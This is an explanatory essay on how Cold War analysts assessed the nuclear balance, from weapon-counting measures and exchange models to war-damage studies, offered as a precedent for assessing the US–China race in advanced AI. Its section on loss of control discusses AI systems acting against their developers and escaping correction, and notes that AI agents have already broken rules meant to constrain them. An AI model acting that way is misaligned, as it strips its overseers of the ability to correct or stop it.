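# Cold War nuclear balance assessments as a precedent for AI

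## Who assessed the nuclear competition, and why does AI raise the question again?

The Cold War was a rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991, and for most of that time each country had nuclear weapons that could reach the other. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a type of weapon that can explode with the force of millions of tons of TNT. Bombers carried the early weapons. From about 1960 both sides added land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles and submarine-launched missiles, and by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

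Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so American officials turned to analysts for help in deciding how many to build, where to aim them and what to offer in negotiations. Some analysts tried to work out which side was ahead, and others tried to estimate what a war would do to each country. They also asked whether a weapon might explode or be fired when no leader wanted it, whether a crisis would tempt either side to attack first, and which agreements might make both safer. Similar questions have now come up about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which American and Chinese developers are competing to build.

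### Net assessment and the intelligence estimate

An intelligence estimate describes the opponent, including how many missiles the Soviet Union had, how accurate they were, and how many more it would build over five years. A net assessment compares two or more rivals, including trends, asymmetries (areas where one side has an advantage), and how each side sees the other. Suppose analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have 300 more missiles in five years. Whether an American president should worry would also depend on facts outside that estimate, such as how many American bombers would be at airfields within reach of those missiles and how much warning their crews would get.

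In a 1973 memorandum to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, Andrew Marshall wrote that net assessments would differ from threat assessments because they would "include as inputs U.S. forces, programs, and policies". Marshall was an economist who ran the Pentagon's net assessment office from that year. The memorandum appears in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010), which draws on declassified papers and interviews with the office's staff and takes a friendly view of them.

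Marshall wanted such a study to offer a diagnosis but no recommendations. A senior official should learn from it whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse, and what was causing it. Counting weapons would not answer these questions. In a 1966 paper, Marshall pointed to Germany's defeat of Britain and France in 1940, when the two sides were equal in forces and equipment. German commanders had found better ways to use what they had.

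The American side was not always easier to assess than the Soviet side. Skypek cites two veterans of the office, Eliot Cohen and Stephen Rosen. Cohen observed that the armed services are not always eager to give a civilian office studies that criticize their own readiness, and Rosen observed that much of the Pentagon's information was imprecise or out of date.

### First strikes, second strikes and their targets

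The strategic balance is the relation between two rivals' long-range nuclear forces, however one measures it. Much of the argument about it concerned who would shoot first. A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the retaliation by forces that survive it. Since only surviving weapons can retaliate, analysts paid close attention to where weapons were based. An enemy can destroy a bomber on a known airfield before it takes off, but a submarine at sea is very hard to find. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) summarises a 1950s Navy study that recommended the nuclear-powered submarine as the only missile launcher with "assurance of survival when deployed in small numbers". The Navy stood to gain from this recommendation, as it was trying to win a share of a mission that belonged to the Air Force.

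Counterforce means attacking the opponent's weapons rather than its cities and industry. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, argued for it in a speech of the same decade. He said that professional soldiers were deterred by the prospect of losing their own means of nuclear attack, whereas the public thought that fear for cities deterred war. The plan he described called for immediate attack on 954 targets, including bomber bases, weapon stores and control centres.

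One purpose of counterforce is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a nuclear attack would do. Air defences and shelters serve the same purpose. But a missile aimed at other missiles is most useful if it hits them before they are launched, so forces that one side buys to limit damage can look to the other like preparation for a first strike. Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, reviewed a set of proposed US forces in December 1961 and remarked that they "inherently have varying degrees of first-strike capability". His review is included in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. First-strike stability means that neither side would gain enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis.

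A country might also strike first because it believes the other side is about to attack. Strategists call this preemption, and they distinguish it from preventive war, which a country starts against a rival that is not an immediate threat but may become one. American policy rejected preventive war, but Brian Gunderson, an Air Force officer, argued in a 1958 briefing that this did not require the United States to wait until after a surprise attack to launch its bombers. Preemption depends on accurate warning, because a country that acts on a false warning starts the war it feared.

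Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which neither side can escape extreme damage from the other, whoever strikes first. A government in that condition may accept it or try to get out of it. Some analysts foresaw it well before it arrived. In 1952, some months before the first hydrogen bomb test, Bernard Brodie, Ernst Plesset and Charles Hitch, then at the RAND Corporation, studied what the new bombs would do to cities. They concluded that large-scale use by both countries "would not fall short of national suicide for both sides". "Assured destruction", a 1960s phrase often confused with mutual vulnerability, was the standard that Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, used to decide how large American forces had to be. They had to be large enough to destroy the Soviet Union even after taking a first strike.

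### Accident, unauthorized use and false alarm

All of this concerns wars that a government intends to fight. A nuclear explosion, or a whole war, could also result from mistakes or disobedience, and the ways this might happen have different causes and remedies.

An accidental detonation is an unintended nuclear explosion caused by a fault, fire, crash or mistake. For example, a bomber could catch fire on the runway and the heat could set off the weapon inside. Engineers can do the most to prevent this, through the design of the weapon. Unauthorized use is the deliberate use of a weapon by someone without the authority to order it. Safer wiring will not prevent that, but coded locks, careful custody and rules that require two people to act together may.

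In a war started by a false alarm, the weapons work as designed, and the people authorized to use them give the order because they wrongly believe an attack is under way. Locks on the weapons don't help, since the person with the codes has been misled. Better sensors help, as do forces that can wait while someone checks the warning. By the 1970s, American warning systems gave about 25 minutes' notice of a missile attack, which allowed the United States to launch its own missiles before the enemy's landed. The National Security Archive describes that option as fraught with the risk of a false alarm.

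The line between authorized and unauthorized use was also less clear than the word "unauthorized" suggests. In 1948 President Truman refused to give the armed services custody of the bombs, and he reserved the decision to use them for the president. Yet Burr recounts that on 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, General Andrew Goodpaster showed him a book of advance authorizations for the use of atomic weapons, meant to ensure that the country "could not be caught by surprise". An officer who fired under one of these would have had the authority to do so, even if no president had given an order that day.

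### The assessing bodies and their division of work

The earliest studies of nuclear war examined only what American bombs would do to the Soviet Union. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a staff of officers and civilian scientists that served the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff from the end of 1948 until 1976, addressed this question in its first report. The group mainly studied whether weapons and attack plans would perform as the armed services promised.

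The Net Evaluation Subcommittee was a small and very secret group under the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. It started as a special subcommittee in January 1953 and became permanent, under its final name, in 1955. At first it mainly studied what a Soviet attack would do to the United States, but from 1956 it was instructed to examine the American attack in equal detail. Its yearly reports to the president described what would be left of each country, and they grew bleaker about American prospects. "Net" in its title meant the result after both attacks, counted in people, forces and industry, which is much narrower than what Marshall later meant by the word.

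McNamara persuaded President Johnson to abolish the subcommittee, which was gone by early 1965. The stated reason was that Pentagon offices already did the same work better. But James Goodby, who served on the subcommittee's staff, remembered McNamara growing visibly angry at the briefing on its last report, which implied that a non-nuclear defence of Europe would be harder and more expensive than he was saying.

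RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the Air Force and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. Its staff studied most areas of nuclear strategy, but their most influential work examined whether American forces could survive a first strike, and therefore how tempting it would be to launch one. Several of its economists followed McNamara into the Pentagon in 1961. They used systems analysis, which compares the cost of alternative forces with what each would achieve, to decide how much was enough. Marshall, who had also worked at RAND, thought the method incomplete because it turned complicated problems into purely quantitative ones.

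The Central Intelligence Agency, founded in 1947, was responsible for counting and forecasting Soviet forces, and everyone who compared the two sides needed its figures. Engineers at the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos (founded in 1943), Sandia (a separate laboratory from 1949) and Livermore (opened in 1952), designed the American warheads and the parts that arm them. It therefore fell largely to them to judge whether a bomb might explode in a crash or whether a thief could set it off. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961 and the State Department absorbed in 1999, worked on what limits both governments might accept and how each could check the other's compliance.

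The Office of Net Assessment came last. Nixon was unhappy with what the intelligence agencies, especially the CIA, told him about Soviet military capabilities, and in November 1971 he set up a net assessment group in the White House under Marshall. A Pentagon directive created a similar post in the Defense Department the next month, and Marshall took it over in October 1973. The office studied the long-run military competition as a whole, including the nuclear balance. Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office disestablished in March 2025 with the intent to rebuild it. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) lists Net Assessment among former and disestablished positions, but accounts of the office's current state conflict.

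### Loss of control and the question it raises

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Definitions differ slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) specifies that there is "no clear path to regaining control" and includes cases in which people passively hand over control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such cases passive loss of control and concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats loss of control as hypothetical. It has not happened on a large scale, although AI agents have already broken rules meant to constrain them.

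In an arms race, a rival's failure usually makes its competitors safer, as Americans would have been if Soviet missiles had not worked. A rival that loses control of its AI, however, could harm them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its peers if it keeps control of the AI and endangers every other state if it loses control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts being overtaken and provoking a war as dangers familiar from past arms races, and loss of control as a new one. But the nuclear competition may have posed a similar danger. A Soviet missile fired by accident or against orders would have hit another country, so American officials had their own reasons to hope that Soviet weapons were safe. Nuclear analysts were thus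 working on a shared danger, meaning harm that would fall on all competitors whichever of them caused it, decades before the problem arose with AI. Loss of control could also change the balance of power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists it among five ways in which artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at human level across a wide range of tasks, could shift power between the United States and China.

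Each of the nuclear analysts' practices has to be tested separately to see whether it would carry over to AI. AI, unlike planes or missiles, is a technology that "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues write. That is a serious problem for any method that starts from a count of forces. It may matter much less for a method that traces how an accident could happen, though that method may have other problems. Testing a practice means asking what the analysts needed to know, how they found it out and whether they were right, and then whether anyone could find out the equivalent about an AI developer and its rivals.

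## How did analysts measure which side was ahead?

American analysts never agreed on what to count when comparing nuclear forces, and by the late 1970s they had more than a dozen measures. Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), written for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, catalogues thirteen of them, chosen by a working group that included Andrew Marshall. It compares American and Soviet scores on most of the measures over time and lists what each one leaves out.

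Most of the thirteen are static measures, which add up some property of the weapons as they stand. They are easy to calculate, but each ignores something relevant. Dynamic measures estimate the outcome of an imagined attack. Analysts can use them to answer "what if" questions, but the answers depend heavily on their assumptions about the attack.

### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

The simplest measure is the number of delivery vehicles, meaning launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), launch tubes on submarines, and long-range bombers. Analysts counted launchers instead of missiles because a silo takes a long time to reload and is harder to hide than a missile. Arms control agreements used the same unit. This measure is weak because it counts a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, a Poseidon missile with ten, and a B-52 bomber with twenty short-range missiles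 as one each. The count also depended on which bombers qualified as long-range. The Pentagon believed the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States, but the Soviet government called it a medium bomber for use closer to home, so Santa Fe Corporation plotted the bomber balance with and without it.

In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. A count of warheads shows how many separate targets a force could attack, but a warhead of several megatons counts the same as one of a few dozen kilotons. The count for bombers is also partly guesswork, because a bomber's load depends on its mission. The 1978 study assumed full loads where enough weapons existed, and warned that the totals were probably too high.

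Throw-weight is the weight that a missile can carry beyond its last booster stage, including warheads, decoys and the device that releases them. It roughly indicates how many more warheads a side could fit on its existing missiles, so it mattered more once the two governments began to limit launchers. The Soviet Union had led in ICBM throw-weight since 1967 because its designers built large liquid-fuelled missiles while American designers built small solid-fuelled ones, and the study projected a lead of 3.8 to 1 by 1986. But throw-weight does not measure accuracy, which matters more in an attack on missile silos.

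### Explosive power and accuracy

Adding up the explosive yield of every warhead exaggerates the value of big ones. A blast spreads through a volume that grows in proportion to the yield, so its radius grows with the cube root of the yield. The area of ground inside that radius grows with the square of the radius, and therefore with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Analysts used this to define equivalent megatons, with the yield in megatons:

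equivalent megatons = number of warheads × yield^(2/3)

By this measure, a 20-megaton weapon destroys a little more than seven times as much as a 1-megaton weapon. The measure suits large, unprotected targets such as cities, but even there it overstates the damage from big weapons, because their blast spreads past all but the largest cities. Many analysts therefore used a smaller exponent, one-half, for yields above one megaton.

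A missile silo is small and strong, so a warhead has to land close to it. Analysts expressed accuracy as the "circular error probable", the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would fall. Counter-military potential, also known as lethality or the K factor, divides by the square of this error, in nautical miles:

counter-military potential = number of warheads × yield^(2/3) ÷ error²

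Halving the error multiplies the score by four, as does making the warhead eight times as powerful.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose missile A carries one 1-megaton warhead with an error of 0.5 nautical miles, and missile B carries three 0.17-megaton warheads with an error of 0.2 nautical miles.

| Measure | Missile A | Missile B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1 | 1 |
| Warheads | 1 | 3 |
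| Total yield (megatons) | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Equivalent megatons | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Counter-military potential | 4 | 23 |
| Chance of destroying one silo with all warheads | 16% | 64% |

Missile A has almost twice the total yield and slightly more equivalent megatons, but missile B is far more dangerous to a silo. Which missile ranks higher depends on the target. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, matches equivalent megatons to cities and other large unprotected areas, the number of warheads to small unprotected targets, and kill probability to silos.

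The last row of the table comes from the kill probability. Analysts described a silo's hardness by the blast pressure it could withstand, and the example assumes 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The formula in the 1978 study supposes that a warhead destroys the silo if it lands within a certain lethal radius and does nothing if it lands outside. If the shots scatter around the target in a normal distribution, then

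chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^(lethal radius² ÷ error²)

The lethal radius of a 1-megaton weapon against a 1,000-psi silo is about a quarter of a nautical mile, and the radius is proportional to the cube root of the yield. Missile A's warhead then has a 16% chance of destroying the silo. Each of missile B's three warheads has a 29% chance, and together they have a 64% chance if the first explosion does not wreck the warheads behind it. Analysts called that effect fratricide.

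Counter-military potential is convenient because analysts can add the scores of several warheads aimed at one silo to find their combined chance of destroying it. Adding scores across a whole force is more doubtful. A warhead's score approaches infinity as its aiming error approaches zero, but it cannot destroy its target more than once, so a few very accurate weapons can inflate the total.

The CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) tried to correct for this. It capped the score of any one weapon at 148 and marked down yields below 0.2 megatons, which would cut missile B's score from 23 to about 18. It also used a "counterforce index", which counted only weapons with at least an even chance of destroying a silo in two shots, equivalent to a 29.3% chance with one. Missile B's warheads, at 28.7%, would not have counted, but slightly better guidance would have given them full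 credit.

### Playing out an attack

An exchange model simulates an attack and the reply, then counts what survives. Santa Fe Corporation began with an ICBM attack on the other side's silos. Its analysts aimed two warheads at each silo where the attacker had enough, assumed that 85% of them would work, counted the surviving launchers, and then swapped the roles. They left out submarines and bombers, as attackers and as targets. They also ignored fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys another, and the possibility that the defender would launch its missiles before the warheads arrived. They conceded that such an exchange was "of course, not possible" and offered it only as a way to compare the two ICBM forces.

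The analysts then varied the inputs by ten per cent at a time. Changes in accuracy affected the number of surviving silos more than changes in yield or hardness did, but accuracy was one of the inputs they knew least about. Estimates for Soviet missiles came from intelligence, and even the American figures were based on a limited number of test flights.

For the retaliatory strike, the study assumed that half of each side's missile submarines would be at sea and that a third of its bombers would survive. It scored the surviving weapons against a mixture of cities, small unprotected targets and hardened targets. Adding hardened targets to the mixture favored the accurate American ICBMs, while adding unprotected ones favored the larger Soviet warheads. None of the mixtures was based on an official target list.

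The CIA thought dynamic measures were of little use for predicting how a war would end, partly because they ignored the timing of an attack. But no other measures dealt with what each side could do after being attacked. Analysts used similar calculations to estimate deaths and the temptation to strike first.

### The balance from 1965 to 1976

In the mid-1960s the choice of measure hardly mattered, because the United States led by a wide margin on every simple one. The Soviet Union then built missiles quickly, passing the United States in deployed ICBMs in about 1970 and in submarine launchers in 1974–75. By November 1976, when the CIA reviewed the previous eleven years, which country led depended on the measure. The Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles, equivalent megatons, missile throw-weight and the area it could devastate, while the United States led in missile warheads, in missile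 warheads and bomber weapons combined, and in counter-military potential. The agency concluded that it had become "increasingly difficult to determine which country holds a strategic advantage".

Simple counts were no longer informative because the two forces had grown apart in design. The number of American missile launchers barely changed after 1967, but over the following decade the United States added several thousand warheads by putting MIRVs on its missiles, and made the missiles more accurate. A count of launchers misses both changes. Soviet planners put their effort into more and larger missiles. The United States also kept about half of its missile submarines at sea at any time, while the Soviet Union kept no more than 15% of its own at sea, so equal numbers of submarines would not have meant equal numbers surviving an attack.

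Writers could now choose a measure that showed either side ahead. The Soviet Union had a large lead in throw-weight when only missiles were counted, but the two sides were roughly equal when bomber payloads were included. Leitenberg complains that the 1976–77 edition of *The Military Balance*, a widely trusted yearbook from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, left American bombers out of its table of equivalent megatons. He says those bombers carried about half of the yield that the United States could deliver.

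Leitenberg also reports that an analyst named Foster criticized totals of this kind for counting each additional weapon as much as the last. A side that can already destroy most of its targets gains little from more weapons. It was therefore hard to say how much a lead was worth, even when everyone agreed on the numbers.

### The missile gap

The first major public dispute about the balance concerned the simplest of these measures, before most of the others came into use. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, ahead of the United States. Over the next few years, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have well over a hundred by the middle of 1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed very few launch sites. In September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and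 25 ICBM launchers.

The gap favoured the United States. In a 1979 interview that Leitenberg quotes, Henry Kissinger recalled that the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 "truly strategic weapons" during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, while the United States had about 2,000.

Counting launchers is a sound way to find out who has more of them, but the count failed because analysts could not see the launchers and filled in the number with guesses about what Soviet factories could produce. Satellites largely solved that problem, and by 1978 Santa Fe Corporation could report little uncertainty about how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. Accuracy is harder to observe, because a new guidance program can be loaded into an old missile without visibly changing the silo, and test flights may not show whether anyone has done so. Measures that came closer to what a weapon could do depended more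 on facts that satellites could not photograph.

### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, called Team B, write its own assessment from the agency's intelligence. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, and its members included Paul Nitze, a former arms control negotiator. They argued that the American intelligence agencies had been too complacent and that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The agencies adopted much of this view in their later joint judgements, the National Intelligence Estimates.

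By the end of the decade, many American analysts also had a more specific fear. They assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American ICBMs by firing some 210 of its own 1,400. The United States would have no comparable new missiles until the mid to late 1980s. The years in between became known as the "window of vulnerability".

After the Cold War, Soviet records made it possible to check these estimates. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

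| | American estimates | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the first MIRVed ICBMs | 470 metres, revised to about 400 after 1976 | 650–700 metres |
| Error of the improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Hardness of missile silos | 5,000 psi, in some estimates 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 psi at most |
| ICBM warheads in the 1980s | about 10,000 by 1988 (estimate of 1981–82) | 6,200–6,500 planned |

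A difference of a hundred metres or so in a warhead's accuracy had a large effect on its chance of destroying a silo. By the formula given earlier, a half-megaton warhead with an error of 250 metres has about a 78% chance of destroying a 1,000-psi silo, and one with an error of 370 metres has about a 50% chance. A 1981 National Intelligence Estimate said that Soviet ICBMs could destroy 75 to 80% of the Minuteman silos they attacked, using two warheads on each, and would be able to destroy about 90% by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached the 75 to 80% level in 1991.

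American intelligence overestimated how well Soviet missiles would survive an attack. In 1978 it expected about 650 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 ICBMs to survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived in 1979. About 40% of the silos could withstand no more than 150 psi of blast pressure. An exchange model that used the American estimates therefore made the Soviet Union look more capable of attack and less vulnerable to it than it was.

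Team B caused only part of the error. The agencies' own estimate of 470 metres already overstated the accuracy of the Soviet missiles, and the panel's influence modestly increased the error. The larger mistake came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for the next generation, which they had not expected until the 1980s, and assumed they had the accuracy forecast for that generation. Missiles that accurate did not enter service until 1988.

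The Soviet accuracy figures would also need some correction, because they come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres and a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. Errors tend to grow with distance, so the correction would probably put the American estimates further off. The records are less conclusive about intentions. They show heavy spending on hardened silos, mobile missiles and command systems that could work after an attack, and Podvig concludes that Soviet planners wanted above all to be able to retaliate. But a government that expected to fight a long nuclear war would have wanted many of the same things. The Soviet Union also developed a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate but did not deploy it, which is better evidence for Podvig's reading.

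### The case for the pessimists

Analysts had reasons for the alarming estimates. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. American forecasts in the 1960s had erred the other way, predicting too few Soviet missiles, so a correction seemed overdue. New American missiles took many years to develop, and a government that waited for proof that Soviet missiles were accurate might have had no time left to respond.

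Others also shared the pessimists' reading of Soviet aims. The CIA itself wrote in 1976, before Team B reported, that the Soviet Union sought a force that could "fight and win" if deterrence failed. Leitenberg, who thought most estimates of American losses were greatly exaggerated, accepted that some American ICBMs were at risk. He also found that Soviet targeting doctrine had called for preemption until at least 1968–69, and apparently until 1975.

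Nitze reasoned that if a Soviet strike could destroy most American ICBMs with a small part of the Soviet force, an American president would hesitate to retaliate, because the remaining Soviet missiles could still destroy American cities. Leaders on both sides would know this in advance, so he thought the Soviet Union could extract concessions in a crisis without attacking.

This is a better reason for the cautious estimates than for the conclusion drawn from them. The argument relied on a calculation that covered only one part of the American force. The submarines and bombers it left out could by themselves have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy, measured by value. Critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin and the former arms control negotiator Paul Warnke doubted that the attack would work at all. They added that no Soviet leader could count on a president's restraint after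 thousands of warheads had exploded on American soil. This second objection did not depend on whether the figures for accuracy and hardness were right.

The dispute largely died down in 1983, when a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. The commission recommended putting the new MX missile in the existing Minuteman silos, even though the United States had been developing the MX partly because those silos were thought to be vulnerable.

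## How did they find that a nuclear war would ruin both sides?

A country can have more missiles and warheads than its enemy and still lose most of its cities in a war. To estimate each side's losses, the staff of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that reported to the president each year, worked through hypothetical nuclear wars on paper. In 1958 they judged that the United States would be badly damaged but would end the war in a stronger position than the Soviet Union. By 1963 they no longer thought that either side could avoid very severe damage, although the United States still had a much larger force.

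### Seven years of imagined wars

The staff set each war a few years in the future. They decided who attacked and how much warning the other side had, wrote a war plan for each country, and worked out which bombers and missiles would get through. They used the resulting list of explosion sites to calculate damage and deaths. National Security Council minutes record that President Eisenhower met the subcommittee right after its 1957 briefing to discuss what kinds of attack future reports should assume. The following year he had the staff aim the American attack at cities as well as military targets.

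The National Security Archive spent more than twelve years getting summaries of the reports declassified. They give these results:

| Report | Imagined war | American dead | Dead on the other side | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Four Soviet attacks in 1960 | 46 to 85 million | – | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet bloc and China | Balance favours the United States |
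| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962 on alerted American forces | 60 million | 96 million in the Soviet Union | Soviet Union suffers more, but both sides can fight on |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48 to 71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union, 76 million in China | Destruction almost too vast to assess |
| 1962 | War over Vietnam that becomes general in 1965 | Millions | Millions | Balance favours the United States, whoever strikes first |
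| 1963 | Ten wars between 1964 and 1968 | 63 to 134 million | About 140 million in the Soviet Union | Neither side escapes very severe damage |

The counts cover different periods, from a month to a year, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The totals also depended heavily on assumptions. The 1957 report projected 85 million American deaths if the attack caught the air defences unprepared, and 46 million if they were on high alert.

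### The war of May 1961

The National Security Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* shows how the staff reached such a result. In their scenario, war begins at midnight, Washington time, on 14–15 May 1961, when two eight-megaton bombs hidden in Soviet diplomatic buildings explode in Washington and New York. Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers attack at the same moment, including eight bombers that have passed through American radar disguised as British airliners. Within half an hour the attack destroys about half the bases of Strategic Air Command, the American long-range bomber force. But the first alert bombers take off six minutes into the war, and after thirty minutes about 450 bombers and radar-jamming aircraft are in the air.

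The staff ended the exchange after thirty hours, when the Soviet bomber force had no usable home bases left. By then 553 weapons had exploded in or near the continental United States, with a total yield of 2,186 megatons. About 70% hit military targets. Twelve million people died at once. Most of the later deaths came from fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions near the ground throw up and the wind spreads. At its widest, lethal radiation covered half the country. After a year, 50 million of the 179 million Americans were dead. A fifth of American industry was in ruins, and radiation had closed another 60% for two weeks to a year. Little remained of the federal government beyond the Vice President and the Secretary of the Interior.

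The simulated American attack immediately killed 71 million of the 952 million people in the Soviet bloc and China, and the toll reached 196 million within thirty days. In the Soviet Union, 114 million of 206 million people were dead after six months.

Yet when the staff compared what each country had left, they concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". About 440 American bombers could still fly, against 67 Soviet ones. The staff thought the United States would in time recover its old standard of living, while the Soviet Union would practically cease to be a world power.

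That conclusion assumed that the alert bombers would get fifteen minutes of warning. Without it, the staff wrote, the balance could favour the Soviet Union instead. They had also played only one Soviet plan against one American plan, and only once, so nobody could tell how much a different Soviet plan would have changed the result. The staff were reassured that earlier reports had reached similar conclusions, but this was weak support because the subcommittee and its predecessors had written those reports too.

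Some of the inputs were badly wrong. The Soviet plan called for 500 ICBMs, many times more than the Soviet Union turned out to have in 1961. The error probably affected the death toll less than one might expect, because the missiles accounted for only 187 of the 2,186 megatons, though they also helped the bombers get through by hitting air defences.

Eisenhower thought the projected damage to the Soviet Union was about right. He asked the staff which targets would best deter a Soviet attack, and in October 1959 they recommended a mix of military and urban targets. They wrote that destroying these would leave the United States in a position "from which to ultimately prevail", and this became a premise of the first integrated American war plan. But the staff added that the United States' ability to prevail would become questionable in the early 1960s, once the Soviet Union had a force of long-range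 missiles.

### The stalemate of 1963

For the 1963 report, the staff changed their method to show a trend. They simulated a war on 1 July of each year from 1964 to 1968, once with the Soviet Union striking first and once with the United States doing so. They held each side's strategy, alertness and warning roughly constant and let the forces grow as planners expected. The results are in the National Security Council's *Oral Report* (1963), the text of the briefing for President Kennedy.

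If the Soviet Union had struck first in 1964, it would have delivered 409 weapons totaling 2,584 megatons and killed 93 million Americans. If the United States had struck first, it would have destroyed most of the Soviet force, but the Soviets would still have delivered 108 weapons totaling 662 megatons and killed 63 million Americans. Striking first would therefore have cut the megatonnage by about three-quarters but the deaths by only about a third. Deaths would have fallen less because the surviving Soviet weapons would all have gone to cities and industry, and the first few dozen weapons to hit the largest cities kill far more people than those that follow.

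The staff then assumed that the United States would have much better forces in 1968 than it had planned. It would have enough missiles to destroy 98 or 99% of the Soviet missiles whose location it knew, air defences that stopped 95% of Soviet bombs, missile defences around 23 cities, and blast shelters for 34 million people. Even if it struck first with these forces, it would lose 51 million people to a Soviet counterattack of 106 weapons. Soviet planners could also get round the city defences by exploding weapons on the ground outside the defended areas. In one such attack, fallout from 136 ten-megaton warheads would kill 47 million people in the defended cities, though a modest shelter programme would save 30 million of them.

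In each of these wars the United States finished with the larger remaining force, as it had in 1958. The staff still reported this, but their first conclusion was now that neither country could emerge without very severe damage, whichever struck first. General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, briefed the National Security Council on 12 September 1963. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that pre-emption no longer offered an advantage. General Johnson thought that nuclear war was now impossible as long as rational men governed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was less sure, because if each side believed that the other would never use nuclear weapons, one might be tempted to push the other too far.

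The 1963 finding was more robust than the 1958 one because it held when the staff varied the year, the attacker and the defences. The exact numbers were much less certain. The State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967) put American deaths from a Soviet second strike in early 1965 at 25 to 35 million, about half the subcommittee's figure for 1964. It estimated that the toll would be 80 to 100 million by 1967.

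### Why defence cost more than offence

Shortly before McNamara had it abolished, the subcommittee showed that the United States could not escape ruin with the forces it was planning. A richer country might still have avoided ruin by spending more. Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general on the Pentagon's research and engineering staff, studied that possibility in 1964 and described the work in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*.

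Kent's team drew circles with a radius of about five miles on a map of the United States and ranked them by the people and industry inside. They assumed that the Soviet Union would aim each missile where it would destroy the most, and would adapt its attack to the defences it faced. The United States could spend money on shelters, missile defence, air defence, anti-submarine warfare, or missiles to destroy Soviet missiles before launch. The team plotted the number of people who would survive against the money spent on each. They then moved money between these options until an extra dollar would save the same number of lives on any of them.

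The Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting*, written for Kent's office in January 1964, contains much of the arithmetic. With no new shelters, 30% of the population would survive an attack on American cities by 400 reliable Soviet missiles. Fallout shelters for everyone, at $5.8 billion, would raise this to 52%. A further $10.4 billion for blast shelters in the biggest cities would raise it only to 58%.

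Returns on missile defence also diminished. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, could keep adding missiles at about $25 million each. The study gives the cost to the United States of cancelling out one more of them with shelters and city defences:

| Share of US industry surviving | Cost of offsetting one more Soviet missile | Multiple of the missile's price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | 3 |
| 60% | $140 million | 6 |
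| 70% | $260 million | 10 |
| 80% | $500 million | 20 |

Defence was expensive because each system protected only the area around it. Each defended area needed a $400 million radar installation and interceptors costing $1.25 million each, and the attacker could aim at an undefended town instead. The defender had to cover more and more places, each worth less than the last, to keep the same share of the country intact.

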